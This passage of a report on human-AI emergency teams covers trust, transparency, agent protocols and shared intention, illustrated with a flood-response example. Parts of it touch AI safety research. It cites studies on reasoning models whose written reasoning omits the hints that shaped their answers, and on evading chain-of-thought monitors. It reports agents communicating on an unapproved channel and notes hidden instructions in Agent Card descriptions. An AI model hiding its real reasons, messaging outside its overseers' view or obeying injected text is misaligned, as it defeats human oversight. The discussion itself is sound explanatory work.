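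The results show how well the robots and people did their tasks. They don't show that the model describes people's trust accurately, because a formula could assign tasks well and still be wrong about what people think of their robots.

#### Trust before anyone has experience

Emergency teams often consist of people and machines that have never worked together, so they need "swift trust", a provisional confidence that lets them start at once. Webb and Hunt describe some of its sources, including stereotypes, certificates and earlier dealings with the organization that provides a robot. For example, a nurse may trust an AI planner because the fire service supplied it, even if she has never seen one of its plans.

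The person who brings an agent into the team may have similar influence. Tielman and colleagues ask whether trust in a manager affects trust in an AI teammate the manager introduces, and they say the influence of trust in the developer is under-studied. If all twelve people on the flood-response team trust the planner because the same official recommended it, their agreement may look like twelve judgments, but it rests on one untested recommendation.

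### Agents that judge people

An agent also has to decide whom to rely on. If the planner needs to find out whether a street is passable, it can ask an engineer, a residents' representative or the forecaster. Researchers use the term "artificial trust" for an agent's estimate of another member's trustworthiness. Some object to calling this trust because they think only people can trust, but the planner must still choose whom to ask, whatever the estimate is called.

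Estimating another agent's reliability can be fairly easy. The planner can compare last night's predicted water level with the gauge reading and update its record of the forecaster. People are harder to assess because, according to Centeio Jorge, there is no objective measure of human trustworthiness to check an agent's estimate against. Researchers who choose what counts as trustworthy behavior and then design a test around it may only confirm their own assumptions.

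Her dissertation reports an experiment in which 54 people collected products in a simulated supermarket at the request of two simple agents. The researchers looked for observable signs of the participants' ability, benevolence and integrity. For example, they treated speed as a sign of ability, favoring one agent as a sign of benevolence towards it, and lying or giving up as signs of low integrity. Participants also rated themselves.

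People who rated themselves as more trustworthy completed a larger share of the requests (a correlation of about 0.5). But participants' overall ratings of their own ability were almost unrelated to how many moves they needed per product. Very few people lied or gave up, so the experiment couldn't show much about integrity. Some participants said they did not see the agents as teammates.

Of the 54 participants, 39 said they had tried to collect as many products as possible, and about half said they had looked for easy ones. Only 15 said they had tried to help both agents equally. An agent might have concluded that a person who ignored its request was unkind or incapable, when the product was just far away. Centeio Jorge therefore distinguishes a person's ability to do a task from their willingness to do it, which depends on factors such as the time and effort required.

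In the flood-response team, treating a missing answer as a wrong one could be unfair and dangerous. Suppose the planner asks a nurse three times how many wheelchairs her ward has, and she doesn't answer because she is treating a patient. If it records three failures and stops asking her, it will get no new evidence, so her low score will never change. It will also lose the one member who knows about the wheelchairs. The planner should record "no answer, busy" separately from a wrong answer, and occasionally ask people with low scores again.

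The planner could also ask people what they are able and willing to do. In another of Centeio Jorge's studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences when the task was not critical, but to put efficiency first when the work was urgent. An evacuation is urgent, but a nurse who says "I can't leave this ward" is expressing more than a preference, so the planner needs that information before assigning her to a bus.

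An agent's judgments can also affect the people it judges. If a representative believes that the planner doesn't trust her figures, she may stop sending them, and so become as unreliable as the planner estimated. Hiding the estimate from her would avoid this at first, but she would have no chance to correct it. It is safer to record specific answers and let people see and dispute the entries about them, without giving anyone an overall score for character.

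### Repair after a failure

Trust repair means regaining some of the trust lost after a failure. The propagation model shows why this may take several successes. With a loss factor of 2 and a gain factor of 1 for direct experience, one bad forecast lowered the doctor's trust from 0.60 to 0.50. Her trust returns to 0.60 only after three good forecasts, because (6 + 3) ÷ (12 + 3) = 0.60, and the river may peak before the forecaster has made three.

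An agent can also apologize or promise to improve. An experiment with thirty participants tested whether a promise works better when the agent also changes its behavior. About a third of the way through a mission, the agents began to act without the person's approval. The agent responsible then promised both groups of participants that it would do better, and for one group it also lowered its level of automation and offered to restrict its cooperation with the other agent. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

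Repairing trust can harm the team. If the forecaster apologizes warmly but still reads the broken gauge, regaining the doctor's trust makes the situation more dangerous. Sometimes the team needs trust dampening, the deliberate lowering of trust that is too high. Tielman and colleagues note that far more research has focused on raising trust than on lowering it. The forecaster could dampen trust by volunteering that it has never predicted a flood on the hospital's stream.

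Webb and Hunt suggest that a team could also change how much trust the task requires. They argue that a team needs enough trust for the task at hand, and that this level changes with the situation. The doctor's 0.60 may be enough to put ambulance crews on standby but not to move patients on ventilators. The team can give her more evidence, or have an engineer check the gauge before anyone moves so that less depends on the forecaster. Their framework is a proposal for teams with robots, and they have not yet shown that managing trust this way improves a whole mission.

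An agent can also fail by going silent. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which one person worked with two robots that became unresponsive and gave little feedback. The flood-response team could easily create this problem by accident. If the forecaster writes to everyone only when its prediction changes, an hour of silence might mean that the river is steady or that the forecaster has crashed. Showing the time of its last update would let members tell the difference.

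#### Correcting what colleagues have heard

A larger team also has to restore trust among people who never saw the failure. Suppose the engineer sees a bad forecast and reports a trust level of 0.3 to the doctor, so her trust falls to about 0.55. An hour later he discovers that a colleague had typed the wrong rainfall figure into the system, and he tells her that his trust is back at 0.9. With the same factors as before, her trust rises only to 0.57, compared with the 0.62 it would have reached without his mistaken report.

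The model adds the correction to the old report but never removes the old report. People may be better at changing their minds, but the drone experiments did not test this. Even so, the nurse who heard about the bad forecast from the doctor may never hear the correction. Whoever reports a failure should therefore name the forecast, so that a later message can withdraw that exact report, and the team should send the correction to everyone who received the original.

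### Records, evidence and new tests

The team already needs a register of what each member is good at. To help members judge whom to trust, the team should add how each member's work turned out during the flood, separately for each type of task. An entry might record that at 6 p.m. the forecaster predicted 3.1 meters at the north bridge for 8 p.m., and that the gauge then showed 3.2. The doctor can look up forecasts for the stream separately from those for the river, and can see if there have been only two.

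Members should pass on this evidence instead of a score. Suppose the doctor checked ten forecasts and found six right, and the engineer checked ten and found nine right. Adding their counts gives 15 right out of 20, or 75%. But if five of the correct forecasts are on both lists, they checked only 15 different forecasts, of which 10 were right, or 67%. They can discover the overlap only by comparing the individual forecasts.

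Evidence takes longer to read than "I trust it", and people can't attach a table to every message during an evacuation. A short summary would often be enough, such as "right on 9 of 10 river forecasts today, I checked them myself". Someone with no first-hand experience should say "I heard this from the engineer", so that the doctor can count the engineer's evidence only once, however many people repeat it. Reasons and stated confidence can help the doctor judge a particular forecast, but they don't replace a record of how accurate earlier forecasts were.

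Records also go out of date when an agent's model changes, so the team retests agents after an update. Tielman and colleagues point out that at least one member of a human-AI team keeps changing, and say that how this affects calibration is an open question. A long record can hide a drop in accuracy. If the old forecaster was right 90 times out of 100 and the new one is right 60% of the time, their combined accuracy is still about 87% after ten new forecasts, and it takes a hundred to bring it down to 75%.

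The team should therefore start a separate record for the new version. Twenty test cases would easily reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, since the expected number of correct answers would drop from 18 to 12. A fall to 80% would be much harder to detect, because the expected number would be 16, and an agent that is still right 90% of the time gets 16 or fewer correct in about 13% of such tests. Until the new version has passed, members should treat praise for the old one as out of date, and the engineer should tell everyone who received his recommendation that the model has changed.

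## What must members disclose to one another?

A record of past forecasts can show the doctor how often the forecaster has been right, but not why tonight's prediction has just risen from 3.7 meters to 4.2. She needs transparency to learn the reason. Transparency is how far members can learn one another's goals, reasons, confidence and actions in time to use them, so the explanation has to reach her before the ambulances leave.

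Many designs for transparency start from situation awareness, a concept the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1990s. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three levels as perceiving the relevant signs, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A nurse has all three if she sees water in the street, realizes that the drains are full, and expects the ambulance entrance to flood.

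### The three levels of agent transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used these levels to build the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, a guide to what an agent should disclose. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, Level 2 why, and Level 3 what it expects to happen and how sure it is. The table applies the levels to a message the forecaster might post at 8:20 p.m.

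| Level | Question | Part of the forecaster's message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | "I am predicting the river level at the hospital road and have switched to the north-bridge gauge." |
| 2 | Why? | "The south-bridge gauge stopped reporting at 8:10, and heavy rain has reached the upper valley." |
| 3 | What does it expect, and how sure is it? | "I expect 4.2 meters at midnight, with an 80% chance of a level between 3.8 and 4.6. The road floods at 4.0." |

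Each part is useful to a different member. The planner learns from Level 1 that the figure it uses for its routes now comes from another source. Level 2 lets an engineer object that the north-bridge gauge reads too high when the pumps are off. The doctor mainly needs Level 3, because "4.2 meters" alone sounds as if the road will certainly flood. If the forecaster's range is accurate and its errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing 4.0 meters is about 74%, so the road would stay dry about one time in four.

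An early experiment supported showing all three levels. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), 30 people directed unmanned vehicles with an agent that recommended plans. When they saw more levels, they were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, and their workload did not rise. But each person had to read information from only one agent.

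In a larger team, reading takes up more time. If three agents each post 150 words every ten minutes, every member receives 2,700 words an hour, which take about 11 minutes to read. Summaries of 20 words would take a minute and a half. The forecaster could therefore state what it expects in the first line and let members open the reasons when they need them.

An explanation can also go out of date. Lou and colleagues argue that a shared understanding may not last when an agent can revise its plan as it works, and that people may feel well informed while they lose control. Their argument is conceptual and concerns one person with one agent, but a team could easily have the same problem. A nurse who read the 8:20 message may still be planning around it at 10:00, so the forecaster should say when it will next update its prediction, and mark the old message as replaced when it does.

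### Disclosure in both directions

Agents also need to know what people are doing and why. In 2018, Jessie Chen and colleagues extended their model to two-way transparency, in which people and agents keep each other informed about their tasks, reasons and expectations, and about who is responsible for what.

A person's message can follow the same three levels. A nurse could write, "We are preparing Ward 3 to leave. We can't start until six ambulances with ventilators arrive. After that, I expect to need four hours." The planner can reply, "I have planned four hours from the arrival of the sixth ventilator ambulance", so that she can correct any misunderstanding.

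A nurse can't keep writing messages all night while caring for patients, so the planner should ask her only for information that could change a vehicle, a route or a time. A "busy" button would let her tell the planner when she is overloaded. Guessing this from slow typing would be less reliable, because slow typing has many causes, and she may not want software to monitor her.

### An explanation packet

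Melih, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence*, propose a fixed format for agents' answers in teams of human experts and AI agents. Whenever an agent finishes a task, it must submit an explanation packet with four parts, which the forecaster might fill in like this:

- **Answer:** The hospital road will flood by midnight.
- **Confidence:** 0.74.
- **Rationale:** The river is rising by 15 centimeters an hour, and rain in the upper valley will keep it rising.
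- **Evidence:** Links to the 8:15 gauge reading and the 8:00 rainfall map.

People also reply in a fixed format. They accept or reject the answer, choose a reason such as "outdated data" or "logical flaw" from a list, and can add a correction. An engineer might reject the forecast as outdated and add that debris has blocked the gauge since 8:00. The system then returns the task to the queue with her correction, may give it to another member, and keeps the exchange for later training.

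The four parts cover most of the three levels, but the confidence figure is the agent's own estimate, which the team can check against earlier packets. If the forecaster gave twenty forecasts a confidence of 0.9 and only twelve were right, members should read its "0.9" as closer to 0.6.

Melih and colleagues tested their framework in a simulated chemical spill, with teams of three people and five agents. Casualties averaged 31.5 with the full framework, compared with 185.4 for people alone and 240.1 for agents alone. They averaged 112.9 when one person could only accept or reject the agents' complete plan. Removing the explanation packets and structured replies from the framework raised average casualties to 119.5 and lowered the experts' trust in the agents from 8.7 to 2.1 out of 10.

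There are good reasons to doubt these enormous differences. The researchers recruited only six experts and report 20 runs per condition, so each expert would have taken part in about 30 runs across the three main conditions that involved people, giving them many chances to learn the scenario. The paper reports no significance tests. Because the researchers removed the explanations and the replies together, the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The paper also calls one figure a "placeholder" and lists universities with addresses in the wrong cities. The packet is a useful design, but these results are weak evidence that it saves lives.

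### What to show people, and when

A packet specifies what an answer must contain, but members need different information at different points in the night. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux et al., 2025) addresses this with HAX, Cisco's framework for designing how people interact with agents. Its five principles are control, clarity, recovery, collaboration and traceability. The designers decide what to show people by using four modes of group work that the psychologist Joseph McGrath described. A group can move between these modes in any order.

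| Mode | What people should see | Example from the flood-response team |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a task | The agent's goals, assumptions and planned actions, before it acts | The planner proposes to reserve 12 buses and assumes that the south bridge will stay open. |
| Solving a problem | Reasons, trade-offs and confidence | The hill road takes ten minutes longer but is less likely to flood. |
| Resolving a conflict | Disagreements, overrides and anomalies | The forecaster and an engineer expect different water levels. |
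| Carrying out a plan | Progress, a log of decisions, and a way to undo steps | Seven of the 12 buses have left, and members can still redirect the other five. |

Scibelli and colleagues illustrate the need for disclosure with a travel-planning system. A booking agent reserves a hotel, a budget agent cancels it and books a cheaper one, and a calendar agent schedules meetings around the first hotel. Each agent has done its job, but the traveler sees only an incoherent plan. In the flood-response team, the planner could similarly reserve buses for a shelter that a resident's representative had already ruled out.

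HAX also provides software that makes agents fill in prepared parts of a screen instead of writing freely. For example, a developer can create a warning box with fields for the prediction, the confidence and the source. The agent must then give a confidence figure, though the figure may be wrong.

The designers propose another agent that would filter, order and adapt the other agents' output before people see it. This could reduce the reading load, but the filter could also leave out important details, like a liaison who passes on "four hours" without mentioning the ventilators, so people should be able to open the original message. The designers consulted more than 40 experts, but they list formal user studies of trust as future work, so it isn't yet clear whether HAX helps people trust agents to the right degree.

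### What an Agent Card leaves out

Members also need some information before an agent joins the team. Agent2Agent is a software standard that lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026 and is still current. More than 150 organizations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

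Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that other software can read. The table compares the card's fields, listed in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, with what the flood-response team would want to know.

| Question | What the card provides |
|---|---|
| What is this agent? | A name, a description and a version number are required. |
| How can other agents reach it? | Connection details and accepted formats are required. |
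| What can it do? | A list of skills is required, each with a description and keywords. |
| Who supplies it? | The provider's name and website are optional. |
| Has anyone altered the card? | An optional digital signature helps detect changes. |
| How accurate is it at each skill? | No standard field. |
| For whom does it act? | No standard field. |

The last two gaps matter most to the team. The planner's card can list "evacuation routing" as a skill even if nobody has tested it, so the card can't replace the team's own register. The company that supplies the planner may have no connection to the hospital that told the planner to reserve buses.

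The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deliberately lets agents work together without revealing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. According to Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, the other side gets a card, a task number and the states that the task passes through, such as "working", "input required" or "completed". These states cover part of Level 1. An agent may add its reasons and expectations but is not required to.

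The flood-response team could fill some of these gaps with extensions, which are extra fields that an agent declares on its card. One example in the specification attaches sources to an agent's output. The team could use an extension to attach all four parts of an explanation packet, and make it mandatory for anyone who sends the forecaster a request.

The standard therefore specifies how agents describe themselves, exchange tasks and report progress, but not what a skill means or whom to trust. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare points out that a skill on a card is only a name with tags and examples, so developers still need a language model or their own list to match tasks to agents. A signature can show that nobody has changed a card since its owner signed it, but a dishonest company can sign its card too. A card's description can also contain hidden instructions for the agent that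 reads it, so the planner should treat a card from an unknown source as a claim, not an instruction.

Even the shared format takes time to adopt. According to MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes*, the company moved its connector from version 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 only in August 2026, and the change broke compatibility with the old version. Two agents that both use Agent2Agent may still need a compatibility setting to communicate.

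### Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

Experiments have often found that people don't make better decisions when an agent explains itself. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Explanations from language models can also lead people to trust the models too much. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

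Suppose the doctor sees 100 forecasts, of which 80 are right. She accepts some and asks an engineer, who is always right, to check the rest.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right forecasts she accepts | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong forecasts she accepts | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Forecasts the engineer must check | 36 | 12 |

In this example, the explanations save the engineer 24 checks but double the doctor's errors. That might be acceptable for deciding where to park a bus, but not for deciding whether to move patients on ventilators.

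The experiments also suggest better ways to explain. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people judged answers more accurately when the wording reflected the model's confidence. The forecaster should therefore keep its rationale short, link to the gauge reading, and write "probably" only when its record supports that level of confidence.

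In both studies, people judged a model's answers alone. A team has an advantage because only one member has to notice a mistake. If each of the twelve people has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, and they check independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will spot it. But if everyone assumes that somebody else has opened the evidence, it may go unread. So the team should name one person to check each important forecast.

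### The stated reasons may not be the real ones

An agent's explanation is harder to check if it doesn't describe how the agent reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

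The planner could mislead the team in the same way. Suppose a hospital manager writes that he prefers the river road, and the planner then recommends it "because it is shorter". The road may be shorter, but the residents' representatives would want to know if the manager's message had changed the recommendation.

Written reasoning can still be informative. The Anthropic test used questions that models could often answer without writing out their reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to solve without written steps. People's explanations aren't fully reliable either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often give plausible reasons for their behavior without knowing its actual causes.

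A team can repeat an agent's decision with one fact changed, which it can't do with a person's. If the planner still recommends the river road after an engineer removes the manager's message, the message probably wasn't decisive. If it switches to the hill road, the stated reason was incomplete. Answers can vary by chance, so the engineer should run each version several times. She could test the forecaster by halving the rainfall figure and checking whether the predicted level falls.

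The team has no time to test every decision this way during a flood. It could run these tests in exercises and, during the flood, test only decisions that are hard to reverse. For other decisions, the evidence deserves more attention than the agent's rationale, because a gauge reading is right or wrong regardless of why the agent cited it.

### When one group may not see another's data

The hospital staff can't share everything they know. A patient's diagnosis must not reach the residents' representatives, who may be the patient's neighbors, but the planner still needs to know what kind of vehicle to send.

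The safest approach is to give each member only the data their task requires, since they can't leak what they never received. The planner can work with "nine patients need ventilators" without knowing the patients' names. Telling an agent a secret and instructing it not to repeat it is riskier. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in situations where people would not have. Newer models may do better.

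People can sometimes be identified even when their names are removed. If the planner's public schedule lists a ventilator ambulance for 14 Mill Street, everyone on the street can guess who it is for. Totals can also identify people. If the number of dialysis patients rises from six to seven just after a neighbor goes into hospital, a representative may correctly infer that the neighbor is on dialysis. The shared schedule could show only the district and the number of vehicles, while the drivers receive the addresses.

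Agent2Agent helps control access to data, but each agent's operator sets the limits. An agent can show a fuller card to users who have identified themselves, and it must return only the tasks that the user may see. Ghumare adds that an agent should give the same reply when a task doesn't exist as when the user may not see it. Otherwise, a representative could ask about "dialysis transport, 14 Mill Street" and learn from the words "access denied" that such a task exists. These controls don't prevent an agent from writing a secret in a channel that everyone reads.

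Confidentiality can also hide a weak argument. If the hospital staff ask for ten buses and refuse to show why, the representatives can't tell whether the staff are protecting patients' privacy or exaggerating their needs. The groups could agree beforehand on someone who may see the hospital's records, such as a doctor from another city. That person could confirm that the hospital needs ten buses without revealing anything about individual patients. The plan should state that it relies on confidential hospital data and name who checked it, so that the representatives know what they haven't seen.

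### Telling people that a member is an AI

People often can't tell which members are artificial, and an agent's persona can affect a group that hasn't noticed it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. People must be told this clearly, no later than the first interaction. Exceptions include cases where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

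The article also covers some published text. If the city used an agent to write a public evacuation notice, it would have to disclose this unless a person had reviewed the text and someone held editorial responsibility for it. In an emergency, reviewing the notice matters more than disclosing the agent's use, because a wrong address could send people towards the water.

A team might lose some cooperation by disclosing which members are AI agents. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko et al., 2019), people played a repeated cooperation game with a person or a program. The program was better than people at getting its partners to cooperate, but only if they didn't know it was a program. But the flood-response team's members need to judge how reliable a forecast is, and they can't look up an agent's record if they think the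 agent is a person.

The legal minimum isn't enough for a team that works through the night, because a nurse who joins at midnight has missed the introductions. Every message from an agent should therefore carry a label with the agent's name and the group it acts for. People should also label an agent's text when they pass it on. "Drafted by the planner, checked by Maria" shows that two members vouch for the message and that one of them is a person who can answer questions about it.

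### Records of what agents tell one another

Much of a team's information will pass between agents without any person seeing it. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents being tested in July had communicated on a channel nobody had approved. People need readable records of the agents' messages to find out what the agents have agreed on, where a mistake started, and whether anyone has broken the rules.

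Suppose the forecaster sends the planner a level of 3.6 meters and ten minutes later corrects it to 4.2, but the planner keeps using the first figure. From the finished route alone, an engineer could tell only that something is wrong. A record of both messages, their times and the figure used in the plan would let the engineer find the error and check other routes for it.

Melih and colleagues' framework keeps a log that members can add to but not change. It also replaces much of the agents' chat with updates to shared objects. For example, an agent might change the status of the south bridge from "open" to "closed" and attach a photograph, and the engineers then see one alert instead of a long conversation. The log is useful only if people can read the entries without asking the same agents to interpret them.

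The log can break confidentiality, because it may contain the hospital's requests to the planner. The team can restrict those entries to the hospital staff and the agreed outside doctor, while everyone else sees only that a request was made and what changed in the plan. The team should also block any connection between agents that bypasses the log. The log will still show only what the agents sent, not everything that influenced them.

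Somebody also has to read the agents' messages. If the three agents exchange 600 messages overnight and twelve contain a serious mistake, a person who reads 50 at random has only about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. Random checks can show whether the agents are generally careful, but they will miss most individual errors. A person should therefore read every message that changes a route, a departure time or a patient's place on a bus before the change takes effect.

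## What would it mean for people and agents to act together?

Team members can tell one another everything they should and still only work side by side, without acting together. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2008) describes two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks next to them at the same speed. All three avoid bumping into one another, and each knows what the others are doing, but only the friends are taking a walk together. The difference becomes obvious when something goes wrong. If one friend twists an ankle, we expect the other to stop, while the stranger may walk on.

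Suppose the flood-response team has agreed to send nine patients on ventilators over the south bridge at 10 p.m. At 9:40 the police close the bridge, and only the logistics planner receives the notice. It finds a route by the hill road that takes 35 minutes instead of 25, which solves the problem as far as its own task goes. But a nurse has packed batteries that run the ventilators for 30 minutes, an engineer is about to send a pump truck to the bridge, and a residents' representative has told forty households to wait for a bus there. Even a person who checked the new route could approve it without knowing about the batteries.

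### Plans that fit together

Bratman thinks a shared intention consists of ordinary individual intentions connected in the right way. An intention, unlike a wish, shapes planning. Someone who intends to go to New York looks for a way to get there, rules out options that conflict with the trip, and doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go. Bratman proposes seven conditions that are together enough for people to share an intention and act on it. The table applies them to the planner and the nurse, leaving aside for now whether an AI agent can intend anything.

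| Condition | The planner and the nurse |
|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together. | Both aim to get the patients to safety, so the planner wants more than a finished timetable. |
| Each intends that the other's intention plays a part. | Neither tries to trick or force the other into the move. |
| Each intends that their detailed plans fit together. | The batteries must last as long as the journey. |
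| Each is willing to help the other if necessary. | If the nurse runs short of batteries, the planner looks for more. |
| Each keeps the intention only while the other does. | If the hospital decides against the move, the planner stops preparing it. |
| Each responds to what the other plans and does. | If the nurse needs ten more minutes, the planner delays the ambulances. |
| All of this is common knowledge. | Both know it, and each knows that the other knows. |

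The second condition excludes cases in which two people each plan to drag the other along. Both intend that they go for a walk, but they don't share an intention to walk together.

The closed bridge threatens the third condition. The planner doesn't know about the batteries, but if it intends the plans to fit together, it has to find out whether they still do. The simplest way is to tell the nurse about the hill road and ask. Bratman's account needs no separate duty to inform, because telling her is a means to something the planner already intends.

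Bratman's theory covers small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet, and excludes an orchestra with a conductor. The flood-response team is larger and may have a leader. Bratman also offers his conditions as sufficient for a shared intention and allows that there may be other ways to form one, so an agent that fails one of the conditions might still share an intention.

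### A commitment nobody can end alone

Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, denies that individual intentions add up to a shared one. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009) gives the example of Ben, who says that he and Celia are going shopping. If someone replied, "I see: you intend to go shopping and Celia intends to go shopping", Ben could fairly object that this isn't what he meant. In Gilbert's view, he and Celia are jointly committed to intending the trip "as a body", which roughly means that they must act together as a single person with that intention would.

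In the basic case, people create a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness for it and all of them know this. In Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, José and Marta are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Marta, unlike a passer-by, may demand an explanation and rebuke him. José also needs her agreement to drop out without fault, unless they agreed at the start that either could leave at any time. These obligations need not be moral, since partners in a crime have them too.

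Gilbert makes an allowance for people who can't go on, who usually say so without asking for permission. The planner can likewise announce that the ambulances can't cross the bridge. But it can't decide alone to leave the patients in the hospital, because that would abandon the common goal. It may choose the hill road by itself only if the members have already authorized it to choose routes.

A joint commitment doesn't require everyone to personally want the result. José and Marta could be walking to the bank together even if both secretly hoped never to arrive. This kind of commitment suits a team of several human groups, because the residents' representatives can commit to a plan that moves the hospital first even if they preferred another order.

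Bratman replies that obligations are common when people act together but not essential. Two people can sing together after telling each other that neither has to continue. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (Michael and Butterfill, 2022) tested whether ordinary people share Gilbert's view. In the first experiment, 92 participants read about two hikers, Ned and Olive, and rated Olive's statement "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill" on a five-point scale. Agreement averaged 4.56 when the two had an ordinary joint plan, 2.43 when both had secretly decided to turn back, and 2.86 when they had never planned to hike together. If neither hiker can end a shared intention alone, the secret change of mind should have made little difference.

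One weakness of the test is that Olive had given up too, so some participants may have rated her statement lower because it seemed dishonest. But participants' ratings of whether the hikers had a commitment also fell similarly, from 4.08 to 2.43.

Michael and Butterfill also report an earlier result that is more useful for a team. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar found that people felt they should notify a partner before dropping out, but not that they had to ask permission. The philosopher Guido Löhr objected that the questions used "should" for notifying and "have to" for asking permission, which may explain part of the difference. The duty to inform therefore seems to have wider support than a ban on leaving without permission, although all these participants were judging people, not AI agents.

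### The duty to inform

Computer scientists needed a version of these ideas that a program could follow. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate by obeying signs, with a convoy, in which they are doing something together. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) show why good individual intentions aren't enough to keep a convoy together. Suppose one driver leads another until the second knows his way home. If the second driver stops because of engine trouble, the first may conclude that the second now knows the way and drive on. If the first takes an unexpected turn, the second may conclude that the first is lost and make other plans. In both cases the convoy breaks up even though neither driver has behaved badly.

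Their solution is the joint persistent goal. Let p be the goal, such as "the ambulances have crossed the south bridge", and q the reason for it, such as "the hospital road will flood tonight". Members have a joint persistent goal when:

- They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
- They mutually believe that each has p as a "weak goal", and continue to do so until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never become true, or that q is false.

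Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. A member has p as a weak goal if the member is still pursuing p, or has privately concluded that p is true or impossible and is trying to make that conclusion a mutual belief. Milind Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), summarizes a version of the definition for whole teams, in which a member who discovers that the goal has become pointless, for example because the river is falling, must also try to make this a mutual belief.

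The planner may therefore stop trying to send ambulances over the bridge as soon as it learns of the closure, but it must then adopt the goal of making the closure known. If it posts a message and the nurse doesn't confirm that she read it, the planner must try again. This lets members keep working when they lose sight of one another, because they can count on someone to tell them if their work has become useless.

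A team's duties depend on which goals it holds jointly. If its only joint goal is "the patients leave the district tonight", the closed bridge creates no duty, because the hill road keeps that goal possible. The team must also commit to the important steps, such as the crossing at 10 p.m.

Even then, the definition requires only that the planner report that the crossing is impossible. The nurse could learn that the bridge has closed and still pack 30-minute batteries. The SharedPlans theory, which Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus published in full in 1996, suits this problem better. As Tambe summarizes it, a group has a full SharedPlan when its members mutually believe that each intends the group to do the action, and agree on a "recipe", the list of steps. Some member or subgroup must have a plan for each step. The others need not know that plan's details, but they must believe that the step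 is possible and intend it to succeed.

Because the planner intends that the nurse succeed in her step, it has a reason to tell her whatever she needs to know for that step, including the 35 minutes. But working out what she needs can require a lot of reasoning about other members' tasks. Real teams also usually have only a partial SharedPlan, in which some steps are missing or not yet taken on by anyone.

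### When is a message worth sending?

Tambe turned these theories into a program called STEAM and tested it with simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players. His earlier pilots had followed coordination rules that programmers wrote for particular situations, and they failed whenever something unexpected happened. In one exercise, a commander ended a battle and flew home alone because no rule made it tell the others. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

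STEAM builds joint goals for the whole mission and for individual steps. Before a step, the leader asks everyone to commit, and the step begins only when all have confirmed. When an agent learns that a step has ended, it tells the others. It also sends any information that the designers have declared the next step depends on. For example, a scout that finishes its search also sends the enemy's position. In the flood-response team, the designers would have to declare that battery packing depends on travel time.

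These confirmations add a lot of reading. If all fifteen members of the flood-response team had to write to all the others, each step would again take 210 readings, compared with 12 if only the planner, the nurse, the engineer and the representative took part.

STEAM therefore weighs the cost of a message against the cost of silence. Let B be the benefit to the team when a step ends in a coordinated way, Cc the cost of communicating, and Cmt the cost of miscoordination. The probability that the others don't already know the fact is τ (tau). Sending a message is worth B − Cc, and silence is worth B − τ × Cmt on average. B cancels out, so the agent sends the message only if:

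**τ × Cmt > Cc**

Suppose a failed departure would waste 90 minutes of ambulance time, and there is a 20% chance that someone who needs to know about the bridge hasn't heard. If the planner says nothing, the expected loss is 0.2 × 90, or 18 minutes. If fourteen members each spend half a minute on the message, it takes 7 minutes in total, so the planner should send it. For a blocked side street that would waste only 10 minutes, the same 20% chance gives an expected loss of 2 minutes, so the planner shouldn't tell everyone. A message to the one nurse whose ambulance uses the street is still worthwhile, because it takes only half a minute.

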